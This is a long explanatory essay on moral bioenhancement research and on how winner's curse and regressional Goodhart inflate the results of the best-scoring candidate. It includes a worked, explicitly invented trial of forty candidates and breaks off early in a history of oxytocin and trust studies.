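# Picking the best moral enhancer: winner's curse, regressional Goodhart and the contrast with AI training

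## Moral enhancers, the measures used to test them, and how a good score misleads

Moral enhancement is the deliberate improvement of a person's moral motives, judgement or behaviour. Parents, teachers and clergy have always practised it in a broad sense, but since the late 2000s philosophers have mostly used the term for biomedical means such as drugs, hormones, brain stimulation and, more speculatively, genetic change. A moral enhancer is any intervention intended to have this effect, whether a pill, a weak current through the scalp or a training exercise. Researchers test candidates on laboratory measures, often with a few dozen volunteers per treatment, and the candidates with the best results attract the most attention. Those results tend to overstate the moral improvement, because part of a high score is luck and part reflects the measure rather than anything moral.

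### Why Persson and Savulescu wanted the research

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the topic prominent with an argument they put forward in 2008 and restated in reply to a critic in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They argue that human moral psychology is still suited to the societies in which humans evolved, which were small enough for everyone to know everyone and had tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Technology has since given a few states the means of mass killing and will soon give them to many more people. Causing great harm is also easier than conferring an equal benefit. Nearly any driver could plough into a crowd tomorrow, but few will ever get the chance to save as many lives. A tiny malevolent minority could therefore bring about what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth permanently impossible.

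Persson and Savulescu look to biology as well as better schooling because they think the main problem is a lack of motivation. People often know what is right but fail to do it. Persson and Savulescu take altruism and a sense of justice to be the core moral dispositions. They argue from evolution and the similarity of identical twins that these dispositions have a biological basis, and conclude that medicine could in principle strengthen them.

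John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, found the argument pessimistic "to the point of paranoia" about cognitive enhancement, and held that moral enhancement must in large part consist of thinking better. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that institutions and culture have already widened the circle of people whom others care about, and stand a better chance than biomedical means of widening it further. Against these objections, Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, defend the fairly modest claim that biomedical means are likely to be one indispensable tool among several, and that the research is worth doing because the dangers are so great. They are not confident that anyone will find a safe and effective method in the foreseeable future, and they do not believe that existing drugs such as oxytocin would make people's concern for strangers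 more equal to their concern for those close to them.

### Candidates and what researchers measure

*Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) lists the usual candidates: the hormone oxytocin, drugs that alter serotonin or testosterone, and devices that stimulate the brain. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (2024) adds psychedelics such as psilocybin, taken alongside psychotherapy or a similar practice. Kudlek also reports that the field has virtually no consensus on what counts as moral improvement. Experimenters therefore choose a proxy, a measured outcome that stands in for moral improvement.

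A common measure of trust is the amount of money a person sends in a trust game. One player receives a sum and may send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the stranger decides how much to return. Experimenters treat sending more as a sign of greater trust. But sending money is also a gamble that may pay off, so a drug could raise the amount by making people bolder or greedier rather than more trusting.

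A second proxy is reaction time. In the Implicit Association Test a volunteer sorts faces and words with two keys, and the test compares reaction times when, for example, white faces share a key with pleasant words and when black faces do. The difference serves as a score for racial bias that the volunteer may not admit to. These scores are less consistent than those from comparable questionnaires. *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* (Martinez, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between a person's scores on two occasions, against about 0.75 for the questionnaires.

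The third measure is moral dilemmas. The best-known pair asks whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five (the switch case), and whether it is acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley (the footbridge case). Philosophers call the answer that saves the most lives utilitarian, and the refusal to use someone in this way deontological. Most people think it is acceptable to divert the trolley but not to push the man.

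The psychologist Sylvia Terbeck ran some of the best-known drug experiments with these measures. She and her colleagues gave volunteers one dose of either a placebo or propranolol, a beta-blocker that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and anxiety. The propranolol group judged harmful acts in close-up dilemmas like the footbridge less acceptable. In a separate study, propranolol lowered average bias on the Implicit Association Test. Molly Crockett and colleagues found that citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, also made volunteers judge harmful acts in such dilemmas less acceptable.

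Terbeck and Francis (2018) summarise their view in the subtitle of their chapter, *The experimental psychology of moral enhancement*: "we should if we could, but we can't". They accept that drugs can shift moral judgements and social attitudes, but they have two objections to going further. First, a drug acting on a network as complex as the brain will probably always have side effects. Second, and more important here, psychologists do not yet have a measure of morality good enough to show that an enhancer works.

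The evidence for this second part is strong. Rewording a dilemma from "kill" to "save" changes the answers. People with antisocial traits are more likely to push the man off the footbridge, so a "utilitarian" answer may come from weak aversion to harm rather than concern for the five. In a virtual reality experiment by Francis, Terbeck and colleagues, most participants pushed the man, while most people who read the same dilemma as text did not endorse pushing him. The two authors add that the studies were designed to show how the brain produces moral judgement, not to enhance anyone, and that a fall in a group's average bias does not mean that every member became less biased. The side-effects part rests more on general pharmacology than on trials of moral enhancers, so it is easier to dispute.

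It is unclear whether a treatment that makes people's answers more utilitarian has improved them. Veljko Dubljević, who reviewed enhancement techniques tried in humans, said there are "significant questions" about this, according to the Neuroscience News article *Current ‘Moral Enhancement’ Technologies Are Neither Feasible Nor Wise*. His review found no evidence that deep brain stimulation affected moral behaviour.

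Later experiments have used more careful measures. In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) gave methylphenidate (Ritalin), atomoxetine or a placebo to groups of about fifty people each. Each volunteer then rolled a die under a cup 25 times, alone in a room, and earned a token payment for each win they reported. An honest group would report wins about half the time, so any excess shows dishonesty in the group without identifying who cheated. The methylphenidate group cheated less than the placebo group. The task is an unusually well validated proxy, since other researchers have found that behaviour in it predicts fare-dodging, misconduct in prison and corruption among civil servants. Kappes and colleagues were looking for a side effect of a study drug, though, not for a moral enhancer.

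### Two kinds of error in one score

Suppose researchers test whether a herbal tea improves sleep. Twenty people drink the tea before bed, twenty drink hot water, and all wear a wristband that records minutes asleep. The tea drinkers average fifteen minutes more. Whether that is a lot depends on how much people's sleep differs anyway, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of one person from the average. If the standard deviation is an hour, the effect size is d = 0.25. This conversion lets researchers compare effects measured in minutes of sleep with effects measured in money sent or milliseconds on a bias test.

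Some of those fifteen minutes may be due to chance in who took part. Perhaps the tea group included three heavy sleepers and the water group a new father. A different forty people would have given a different number, maybe five minutes or thirty. This is sampling error, the part of a measured effect that comes from which people the researchers happened to test. It shrinks as the sample grows, because heavy sleepers and new fathers are spread more evenly between two large groups.

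Now suppose that the wristband records a person lying still as asleep, and that the tea makes people's limbs heavy without making them drowsy. The wristband will record extra sleep that nobody had. Proxy error is this difference between an intervention's effect on the proxy and its effect on what the proxy stands for. Testing ten thousand people would not reduce it, but would only give a very precise estimate of how long people lie still. The error depends on both the tea and the wristband, so a treatment that didn't affect people's limbs could have no proxy error on the same device.

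Many things can change a person's score on a moral test without changing their morals. A drug that dulled people's horror of doing harm would lead them to give more utilitarian answers to the footbridge dilemma without making them care more about the five people who would be saved. Errors of this kind are hard to avoid because the accepted definitions of moral enhancement concern motives, which researchers have to infer from what people do or say in games and questionnaires. Thomas Douglas's test, which *Rage against the authority machines* sets beside a similar one from Persson and Savulescu, is whether the person ends up with "morally better motives than she had previously". Researchers can rule out some rival explanations. Kappes and colleagues measured mood and attention along with dishonesty, and concluded that neither accounted for the drop in cheating.

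### From oil leases to the winner's curse

When only one tea is tested, sampling error is as likely to raise its score as to lower it. If someone tests many teas and keeps the one with the best score, sampling error is more likely to have raised that score than lowered it.

Oil companies learned this by overpaying for drilling rights. In 1971 three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why companies had for years earned such poor returns on leases in American offshore waters. The government sold the leases by auction. The oil under a given tract is worth about the same to every company, but nobody knows the amount in advance, so each company relies on its own geologists' estimate. Suppose the tract is worth $10 million and the estimates range from $5 million to $20 million. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the $20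 million estimate will tend to bid highest, win and overpay. Winning therefore suggests that the company's estimate was too high, especially if there were many bidders. A prudent company bids below its own estimate and takes the number of rivals into account.

Statisticians and geneticists borrowed the term winner's curse from auctions to describe the upward bias in the measured effect of whatever was chosen because its measured effect was large. Selecting results for statistical significance is enough to produce this bias. Kappes and colleagues simulated their experiment before running it, and found that fifty people per group with 25 rolls each would detect a change of six percentage points in reported wins about 85 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, a difference has to reach about four points to be statistically significant. If a drug's true effect were two points, most trials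 would find nothing significant, and any that found a significant benefit would report at least about twice the true effect. One would expect most candidates to have small effects, which selecting for significance exaggerates, though this doesn't show that the methylphenidate result is inflated.

The same thing happens when the selection is among people. Martinez and colleagues gave 81 volunteers a small dose of lorazepam, an anxiety drug, on one day and a placebo on another. They found no significant change in a morality version of the Implicit Association Test, in a questionnaire on justice or in ratings of praise and blame. Volunteers who scored high on the placebo day did tend to drop further on the lorazepam day, and the researchers took this as support for the idea that the brain system lorazepam acts on plays a role in moral cognition. But chance could also explain this pattern. When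 a test's scores agree only moderately from one day to the next, a very high score is partly luck, and the luck does not carry over. High scorers would have tended to drop somewhat between two placebo days too.

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the name "optimizer's curse" to the version of the winner's curse that involves no rival bidders. If a manager makes unbiased estimates of the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project will on average be worth less than estimated, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Smith and Winkler proposed shrinking the estimates toward a prior mean before comparing them, and shrinking the noisier ones more. The optimizer's curse describes a researcher choosing among enhancers more exactly than the auction version does, though people in most empirical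 fields call both the "winner's curse".

### Goodhart's law and its four types

The sleep tea's heavy limbs are one example of a wider group of failures. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, argues that several different failures go by Goodhart's name and sorts them into four types. Most of its examples come from basketball, where height is a fair proxy for ability.

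- In regressional Goodhart, choosing on a proxy also chooses for the difference between the proxy and the goal. A random seven-footer in his twenties would probably lose to the best player, who stands only six foot three.
- Extremal Goodhart arises when selection reaches extreme cases in which the usual link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at eight foot eleven, needed leg braces to walk.
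- Causal Goodhart is the mistake of pushing on something that goes along with the goal but does not cause it, as when someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- Adversarial Goodhart needs other people, who learn what the proxy is and game it. Aspiring professionals may lie about their height.

All four types have moral counterparts. An experimenter who paid volunteers a bonus for every pound they sent in a trust game would increase the amount sent without increasing trust, which is the causal type. Volunteers who guess that a study is about honesty may behave better than usual, a mild case of the adversarial type, and Kappes and colleagues hid their die task among other games partly for that reason. *“Moral Enhancement” Is Science Fiction, not Science Fact*, in Scientific American, described something close to the extremal type. Disapproval of lying usually goes with good judgement,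 but if that one response were strengthened until it overrode the others, a person might conclude that one must not lie to a serial killer about where his intended victim is.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without anyone gaming the measure and without extreme scores, and it is the type that matters most in an ordinary comparison of treatments. Garrabrant calls it the most benign of the four types and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal differ at all. He names the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as instances of it. Some later writers dispute whether it belongs among the four types. In a trial, the goal is the true effect of the treatment on the measured outcome, the proxy is the effect found in the sample, and the noise between the two is sampling error.

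Proxy error adds to this error in the same way. If the sleep laboratory tests ten teas with the wristband, the tea that ranks first is probably a decent one. It probably also had a few heavy sleepers among its drinkers, and it probably keeps people lying still more than the other nine do. All three push a tea up the ranking, and the laboratory can't tell from the ranking how much each contributed.

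Repeating the experiment removes only part of the exaggeration. If two hundred new people drink the winning tea and wear the same wristband, the heavy sleepers will average out and the measured effect will fall. The remaining effect will look well established, but it will still include all the time people spent lying still that the wristband counted as sleep. Similarly, a successful replication of a moral enhancer study with the same trust game or the same dilemmas corrects for exaggeration due to chance, but not for exaggeration due to the measure.

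For the regressional case, Garrabrant advises choosing the highest scorer anyway, since it is still the best bet, but estimating its value another way, ideally with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. The laboratory might pick its tea by wristband and then judge it by electrodes on the scalp. A psychologist would have to pick an enhancer by, say, dilemma answers and then see whether the people who took it cheat less at dice. The dice game is a real check only if whatever inflated the drug's score on the dilemmas does not also inflate its score at dice, which can't be assumed for a drug that acts on mood, arousal and attention all at once.

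## An invented trial of forty candidates, worked in numbers

The sleep laboratory could not tell how much luck had added to its best tea's score and how much the wristband had added. In an invented trial we know the true effects, so we can separate the two errors exactly. The forty moral enhancers in this trial and all their figures are invented, though the figures resemble those of small laboratory experiments in psychology.

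### The set-up

Each of the forty candidates gets its own trial. Thirty volunteers take the candidate, thirty others take a placebo, and all sixty play a trust game. The proxy is the amount of money they send, and the researchers express the difference between the two groups as an effect size, d. The forty trials use 2,400 people in total.

Each candidate has a true proxy effect, which is the d the researchers would find if they could test an unlimited number of people. Across the forty candidates, these effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15. About two-thirds of them lie between −0.15 and 0.15, and roughly one in forty is above 0.30. Half of the candidates make people send less money. About four in five have effects smaller, in either direction, than the 0.2 that psychologists usually call small.

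The measured effect is the true effect plus sampling error. The typical size of the sampling error is the standard error, which depends only on the size of the groups. If people differ from one another by one standard deviation, the average of 30 people has a variance of 1/30. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 2/30, and its square root is the standard error:

√(2/30) = 0.258

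Sampling error is thus larger than the real differences between the candidates, which have a standard deviation of only 0.15. Since the two are independent, their variances add up. The variance of the measured effects is 0.0225 + 0.0667 = 0.0892, and their standard deviation is 0.299. The share of that variance that comes from real differences is the reliability of the measured effects, B:

B = 0.0225 / 0.0892 = 0.25

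Three-quarters of the variation in the results is noise. The researchers pick the candidate with the largest measured effect. The highest of forty random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured effect will be about 2.16 × 0.299 = 0.65. This result would look respectable on its own, at two and a half standard errors from zero and with a p-value of about 0.01, but the winner's true proxy effect is, on average, 0.16.

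### Why only a quarter of the effect is real

The 0.16 comes from multiplying 0.65 by B, and the reason for doing so takes a few lines. Call the candidate's measured effect m, its unknown true effect t, the spread of true effects τ (0.15) and the standard error s (0.258). Two things make a given value of t more or less credible. Large true effects are rare, and the frequency of t is proportional to exp(−t²/2τ²). A true effect far from m would also have needed a large sampling error to produce m, and the chance of that is proportional to exp(−(m − t)²/2s²). Multiplying the two gives the credibility of t once m is known:

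exp(−½ [t²/τ² + (m − t)²/s²])

This is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak, where the expression in square brackets is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives t/τ² = (m − t)/s². Solving for t gives

t = m × τ²/(τ² + s²)

and the fraction on the right is B. Hence

E[true | measured] = B × measured

where E stands for the average over many candidates with the same measured effect. The bias is what remains after subtracting this from the measured effect:

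bias = measured − B × measured = (1 − B) × measured

For the winner that is 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.48.

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) compares this formula with one that seems to contradict it. If the true effect is held fixed and the trial is repeated many times, the measured effects average out to the true one, so there is no bias. Both statements are correct. A statistician designing a trial can reason from a fixed true effect to the results it might produce. Someone reading the published result has to reason back from the measured effect to the true one, and for that reader the bias is (1 − B) × measured.

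The formula needs no extra term for the selection among forty candidates, because the researchers choose the winner by measured effects alone. Once they know that the winner measured 0.65, the other thirty-nine results give them no more information about its true effect. A candidate that measured 0.65 in the only trial ever run would have the same expected true effect, provided it came from the same population of candidates. Choosing the best of forty makes it very likely that the winner has a large m, and hence a large bias.

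The 0.16 is an average, so the true effect of a candidate that measured 0.65 could be quite different. The bell curve above has a standard deviation of 0.13, which leaves about one chance in ten that the winner makes people send less money. The researchers would normally report a 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured effect, here from 0.14 to 1.15. For a winner like this, the interval contains the true effect only about 57 per cent of the time. In a related result, Van Zwet and Cator proved that when the true effect is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the 95 per cent interval around a significant estimate misses it more than 5 per cent of the time.

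Correcting the estimate does not produce a better drug. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says that the correction removes the predictable disappointment of regressional Goodhart but gives the chooser no information beyond what was in the proxy. Every group in the trial has thirty people, so the researchers multiply all forty results by the same 0.25. The ranking doesn't change, and the same candidate wins.

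The order can change when the trials differ in size. Suppose another candidate measured 0.45 in a trial with 200 people per group. Its standard error is 0.1, its reliability is 0.69 and its expected true effect is 0.31, about twice that of the candidate that measured 0.65 with 30 per group. Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme case, in which a coin toss adds 10 to the true value or subtracts 10 from it, while true values are rarely more than 2 away from zero. A score of 10.5 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, and a score of −8 means a true value of 2, so someone who ranked by raw score would choose the worse of the two.

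How much a winner disappoints also depends on how close the competitors are. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates an example from the original paper in which a decision-maker picks the best-looking of three options. Measured in standard deviations of the estimation error, the average disappointment is 0.85 when the three are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error. Widely separated options are easy to rank, so luck seldom decides the winner. The true effects of the forty invented candidates have a standard deviation of only 0.58 standard errors, so they are close together and luck strongly affects which one wins.

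### From money sent to moral conduct

The correction so far has removed only what sampling error added to the winner's result. The remaining 0.16 is a real effect on the proxy, the money people send to strangers, but the goal was to find a drug that improves moral conduct. Suppose that each candidate also has a true moral effect, meaning its effect on how well people treat others in daily life. Suppose that these moral effects have the same mean and spread across the candidates as the proxy effects, and that the two correlate at 0.3. Candidates that raise the money sent by more than average then tend to improve conduct by more than average, but with many exceptions.

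When two quantities have the same spread, the correlation is also the slope of one on the other. A candidate whose proxy effect is 0.10 above average has a moral effect 0.03 above average. The winner's expected moral effect is therefore 0.3 × 0.163 = 0.05, about a thirteenth of the 0.65 in the headline. The two corrections multiply:

E[moral | measured] = 0.3 × B × measured

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), a paper on online experiments, combines the two errors in a similar way. It defines a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This quality depends on how strongly the true effects on the proxy and the outcome are correlated, and on the ratio of sampling noise to real variation in the proxy effects. In the invented trial, that ratio is 0.0667/0.0225, or about 3. With 30 people per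 group, the noise cuts the correlation between the candidates' estimated proxy effects and their true effects on moral improvement from 0.3 to 0.3 × √B = 0.15.

The 0.3 is a correlation across candidate drugs, not across people. The dice task that Kappes and colleagues used is well validated across people, but a drug that reduces cheating at dice may not reduce cheating elsewhere. It might only make volunteers more attentive to the rules of a boring task, in which case its effect on the dice would have little to do with its effect on fare-dodging.

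To estimate a correlation across candidates, researchers would need many treatments with measured effects on both outcomes, and the estimate could still be wrong. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) distinguishes the association between true effects from the association between estimated effects. A treated group that happens to contain several unusually generous people will send more money and also behave better in other ways, which raises the estimated effects on both outcomes even if the treatment did nothing. Across many small trials, this can make a proxy look far better than it is.

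The true correlation may well be lower than 0.3, and it could be zero or negative. At zero, the winner would on average be no better morally than a candidate picked at random. If treatments raised the money sent mostly by making people reckless, the correlation might be −0.3, and the winner would on average make people's conduct worse by 0.05.

### Five hundred people per group

The usual remedy for noisy results is a larger sample. With 500 people in every group, the programme needs 40,000 volunteers. The standard error falls to √(2/500) = 0.063, the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.163, and the reliability rises to 0.0225/0.0265 = 0.85. The table shows the averages for the winner at several group sizes.

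| People per group | Reliability B | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true proxy effect | Winner's moral effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

As the groups grow from 30 to 500, the best observed result shrinks by almost half, while the true effect of the drug that produced it nearly doubles. A funder who compared the two programmes by their best result would prefer the one with groups of 30, which picked the worse drug.

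Sampling error inflates the winner's score by 0.48 with 30 people per group, but by only 0.05 with 500. Proxy error accounts for 70 per cent of the winner's true proxy effect at every group size. That is 0.11 in the smaller trial and 0.21 in the larger one, where the true proxy effect is larger. The moral effect rises from 0.05 to 0.09, because ranking the candidates more accurately on the proxy also ranks them slightly more accurately on morals, but no number of volunteers can raise it above 0.10.

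If the proxy's correlation with the moral effect were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the small programme of 2,400 people would find a winner with an average moral effect of 0.10, as good as it would find with the old proxy and unlimited volunteers. Even raising the correlation to 0.4 would help about as much as enlarging each group from 30 people to 72, or testing about 300 candidates instead of 40.

Scannell and Bosley (2016) found much the same for drug development. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, they modelled the search for new medicines as a series of imperfect tests and asked why it had become so much more expensive even as laboratory tools improved. They separate reliability, which larger samples can raise, from predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of the candidates would match that of a more definitive later measure if samples were very large. In their model, when good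 candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test and the clinical outcome can offset a tenfold, and sometimes even a hundredfold, change in how many candidates the test can handle. The gain in the invented trial is smaller because picking the best of forty is a much less severe search than picking one medicine from a library of molecules.

### Planning the follow-up

Suppose the researchers with 30 people per group now want to confirm their winner. They need to choose a sample size, and the standard approach is to aim for a power of 80 per cent. Power is the probability that a trial will find a statistically significant effect if the effect really has the assumed size. In Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, power reaches 80 per cent when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The number of people in each group follows from setting √(2/n)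 equal to the effect divided by 2.8:

n = 2 × (2.8 / effect)²

A follow-up trial would need 38 people per group if the true effect equalled the measured 0.65, but about 590 per group at the expected true effect, 0.163 before rounding. A team that trusted its first result would recruit 76 people when it needed nearly 1,200, and its trial would have about an 11 per cent chance of finding a significant effect. Confirming the moral effect of 0.05 on a direct measure of conduct would take about 6,600 people per group.

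*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same chain of events in medicine. An early study finds a hazard ratio of 0.65, meaning that patients on the drug suffer the bad outcome at 65 per cent of the rate of other patients. The researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. The true ratio is 0.92, and the confirmatory trial finds no effect. People conclude that the result failed to replicate, but the drug was the same in both studies and the first one had overestimated its effect.

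This mistake is often hard to notice in small studies. Gelman and Carlin point out that any significant estimate from a small study has to be large, so a power calculation based on that estimate will make the study look big enough. They recommend taking the assumed effect from outside the study, such as from a review of similar treatments, but published effects are themselves often too large.

### A significance threshold does the same

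Most researchers test one candidate instead of ranking forty, and publish the result if it is significant. As in the dice experiment, that filter alone inflates the estimate. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023), which covers genetic studies that compare about a million variants, adopts separate names for the two sources of inflation. It uses "ranking bias" for the inflation that comes from ordering many results and looking at the top ones, and "selection bias" for the inflation that comes from keeping only the results that pass a threshold.

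In the invented trial, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.51, from zero. On average, fewer than two of the forty candidates reach significance in the hoped-for direction. Their measured effects average 0.63 and their true proxy effects 0.16, almost the same as for the top scorer. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes a nearly identical case, with a true effect of 0.20 and 33 people per group, where a researcher can reach significance only by overestimating the effect, by a factor of about two and a half.

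Gelman and Carlin define the type M (magnitude) error, or exaggeration ratio, as the average factor by which significant results overestimate the true effect, and the type S (sign) error as the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign. Both depend on the true effect and the standard error, so they can be calculated before any data come in. A candidate with a true proxy effect of 0.163, or 0.63 standard errors, has a power of about 10 per cent. When it reaches significance, its measured effect is on average 3.8 times the true one and has the wrong sign about one time in twenty. At 80 per cent power the exaggeration ratio would be 1.12. Van Zwet and Cator proved that this ratio always falls as power rises, which others had shown only by simulation.

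One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that reported a difference of 17 percentage points in women's voting preferences between phases of the menstrual cycle. Polls show that few voters change their minds during a presidential campaign, so Gelman and Carlin assumed a true difference of 2 points at most. The study's standard error was 8.1 points. If the true difference is 2 points, the study's power is 6 per cent, and a significant result would exaggerate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average and have the wrong sign 24 per cent of the time.

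The calculation depends heavily on the assumed true effect, and someone who thought a difference of 10 points was plausible would calculate much less exaggeration. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), the psychologist Daniël Lakens reports that Gelman has since described these error calculations as mainly rhetorical and not a method he would use in practice. This surprised Lakens, because the 2014 paper recommends them both before and after data collection. The objection matters less for the invented trial, where the true effects are known by construction. In a real trial, the exaggeration ratio is best treated as a warning about the design, and it is a poor basis for estimating the true effect.

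Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated the inflation in real medical trials using 23,747 trials from the Cochrane Database, the main collection of systematic reviews in health care. They estimated a median power of 13 per cent. If a trial with that power reaches significance, it exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. An estimate that only just reaches significance, from a trial of unknown power, typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. The second factor is smaller because a significant result is some evidence that the trial had more power than most.

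The invented trial is noisier than the typical trial in the Cochrane database. Its median candidate has a true effect of 0.39 standard errors, which gives a power of about 7 per cent, but a quarter of the Cochrane trials have power that low or lower.

van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, give the inflation in the units of the invented trial. They fitted a model to 18,368 trials of 1,635 questions and generated an artificial copy of the database, in which the true effects are known. Measured effects overstated the size of the true ones by 0.10 on average, and by 0.21 among trials that reached significance. Shrinking each estimate towards zero left a bias of only −0.01 among the significant trials. The overstatement among significant results in the invented trial is more than twice 0.21, mainly because its candidates do so little. The median size of a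 treatment's average effect in the 2025 analysis is 0.28, against 0.10 for the invented candidates.

A stricter threshold would prevent some false discoveries but make the exaggeration worse. The common Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests, so with forty tests a candidate would have to measure at least 0.83 to pass. In about nine programmes out of ten, no candidate would pass in the right direction. A candidate that did would measure about 0.92 and have a true proxy effect of about 0.23, so the gap would be 0.69 instead of 0.48.

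### Changing the assumptions

Of the assumptions behind this arithmetic, the spread of the true effects matters most. If their standard deviation were 0.05 instead of 0.15, the winner with 30 people per group would have a measured effect of 0.57 and a true proxy effect of 0.02. If it were 0.20, the measured effect would be 0.71 and the true effect 0.26. The measured effect is only about a quarter larger in the second case, but the true effect is more than ten times as large.

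Researchers can estimate the spread of the true effects by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the variance of their forty measured effects, but the estimate is rough. The estimated variance would be 0.0225 on average, with a standard error of 0.020, so a reasonable range for the standard deviation of the true effects would be about 0.05 to 0.2. The researchers could not rule out that all the candidates are equally useless. Demski and Garrabrant point out more generally that a correction for regressional Goodhart is only as good as the chooser's prior beliefs about the true values, and that it is often too hard to compute.

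The assumption of a zero mean is easier to relax. Researchers test candidates because they have some reason to think they will work, so the average true effect may well be positive. If it were 0.10, the formula would pull each result towards 0.10 instead of towards zero:

E[true | measured] = 0.10 + B × (measured − 0.10)

The winner's measured effect would then be 0.75 and its true proxy effect 0.26. The gap is still 0.48, because adding 0.10 to every candidate's proxy effect changes neither the noise nor the ranking. The moral effect would stay at 0.05 unless the candidates also improved conduct on average. Some newer methods allow the average true effect to differ from zero. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this and also gives each effect its own spread.

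A normal distribution probably has too few large effects, because in collections such as the Cochrane trials most treatments do little and a few do a great deal. In 2020, van Zwet and colleagues needed a mixture of four normal curves to describe the Cochrane trials, and one curve, covering 7 per cent of trials, was far wider than the others. In 2025, van Zwet and colleagues fitted a t distribution with about five degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than a normal curve.

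Suppose that 90 per cent of the invented candidates have true effects with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the other 10 per cent have a standard deviation of 0.37. The overall standard deviation is still 0.15. At a measured effect of 0.3, the expected true effect falls from 0.08 to 0.05. At 0.65 it barely changes, rising from 0.16 to 0.18. At 1.0 it rises from 0.25 to 0.56, because such a result is more likely to come from one of the few strong candidates than from a weak one with extraordinary luck. Thick tails in the true effects therefore raise the expected true effect of an exceptional result, while thick tails in the errors would lower it.

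Tweedie's formula, which Forde and colleagues describe, corrects the measured effects without assuming a shape for the distribution of true effects. It works with z, the measured effect divided by its standard error. It estimates the true effect, also in standard errors, as z plus the slope of the logarithm of the density of all the z-values at that point. The density is how common results of that size are, so in principle the researchers can estimate the correction from their own data. If the measured effects follow a normal distribution, the formula gives B × z again. The slope is hard to estimate in the tail, where the winner lies and results are scarce. A genetic study has a million variants from which to estimate the density, and even there Forde and colleagues treat the tail as a weak point. With forty candidates, the slope near the top would depend on two or three results.

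Sampling errors are independent only if each candidate has its own placebo group. A real programme would probably save money by comparing all forty candidates with the same 30 people on placebo, which cuts the total from 2,400 volunteers to 1,230. If those 30 people happen to be stingy, all forty candidates look better, perhaps enough for the entire field to seem effective, but the ranking doesn't change. Only chance differences between the treated groups can now put the wrong candidate first. On average, the winner has a measured effect of 0.51 and a true proxy effect of 0.21, so it is better than the winner of the larger programme and its result is less biased. Multiplying that result by 0.25 would overcorrect it, since the other thirty-nine results now carry information about how stingy the placebo group was.

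The true effects may not be independent either. If eight of the forty candidates were drugs that raise serotonin, their true effects would probably be similar, and the programme would have fewer than forty separate chances of finding something good. Each drug's result would also be evidence about the other seven. If one measured 0.65 while the others averaged close to zero, the researchers should expect its true effect to be below 0.16, and if all eight did well, they should expect it to be higher.

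## Oxytocin and trust, 2005 to 2026

In the invented trial, we knew the true effects from the start. Researchers with a real candidate have to keep testing it to find out how much of the first result was luck. They have spent twenty years retesting oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. It is the closest example in the moral enhancement literature of an early winner that we can follow through later tests.

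### A nasal spray and 58 men

In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues published "Oxytocin increases trust in humans" in *Nature*. In their experiment, some volunteers inhaled 24 international units of the hormone through the nose and others a placebo, then played the trust game as investors. In a later version from Fehr's group, according to AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, each player starts with 12 euros and the investor sends 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. The sum sent is tripled, so an investor who sends everything leaves the partner with 48 euros and needs at least 12 back to break even.

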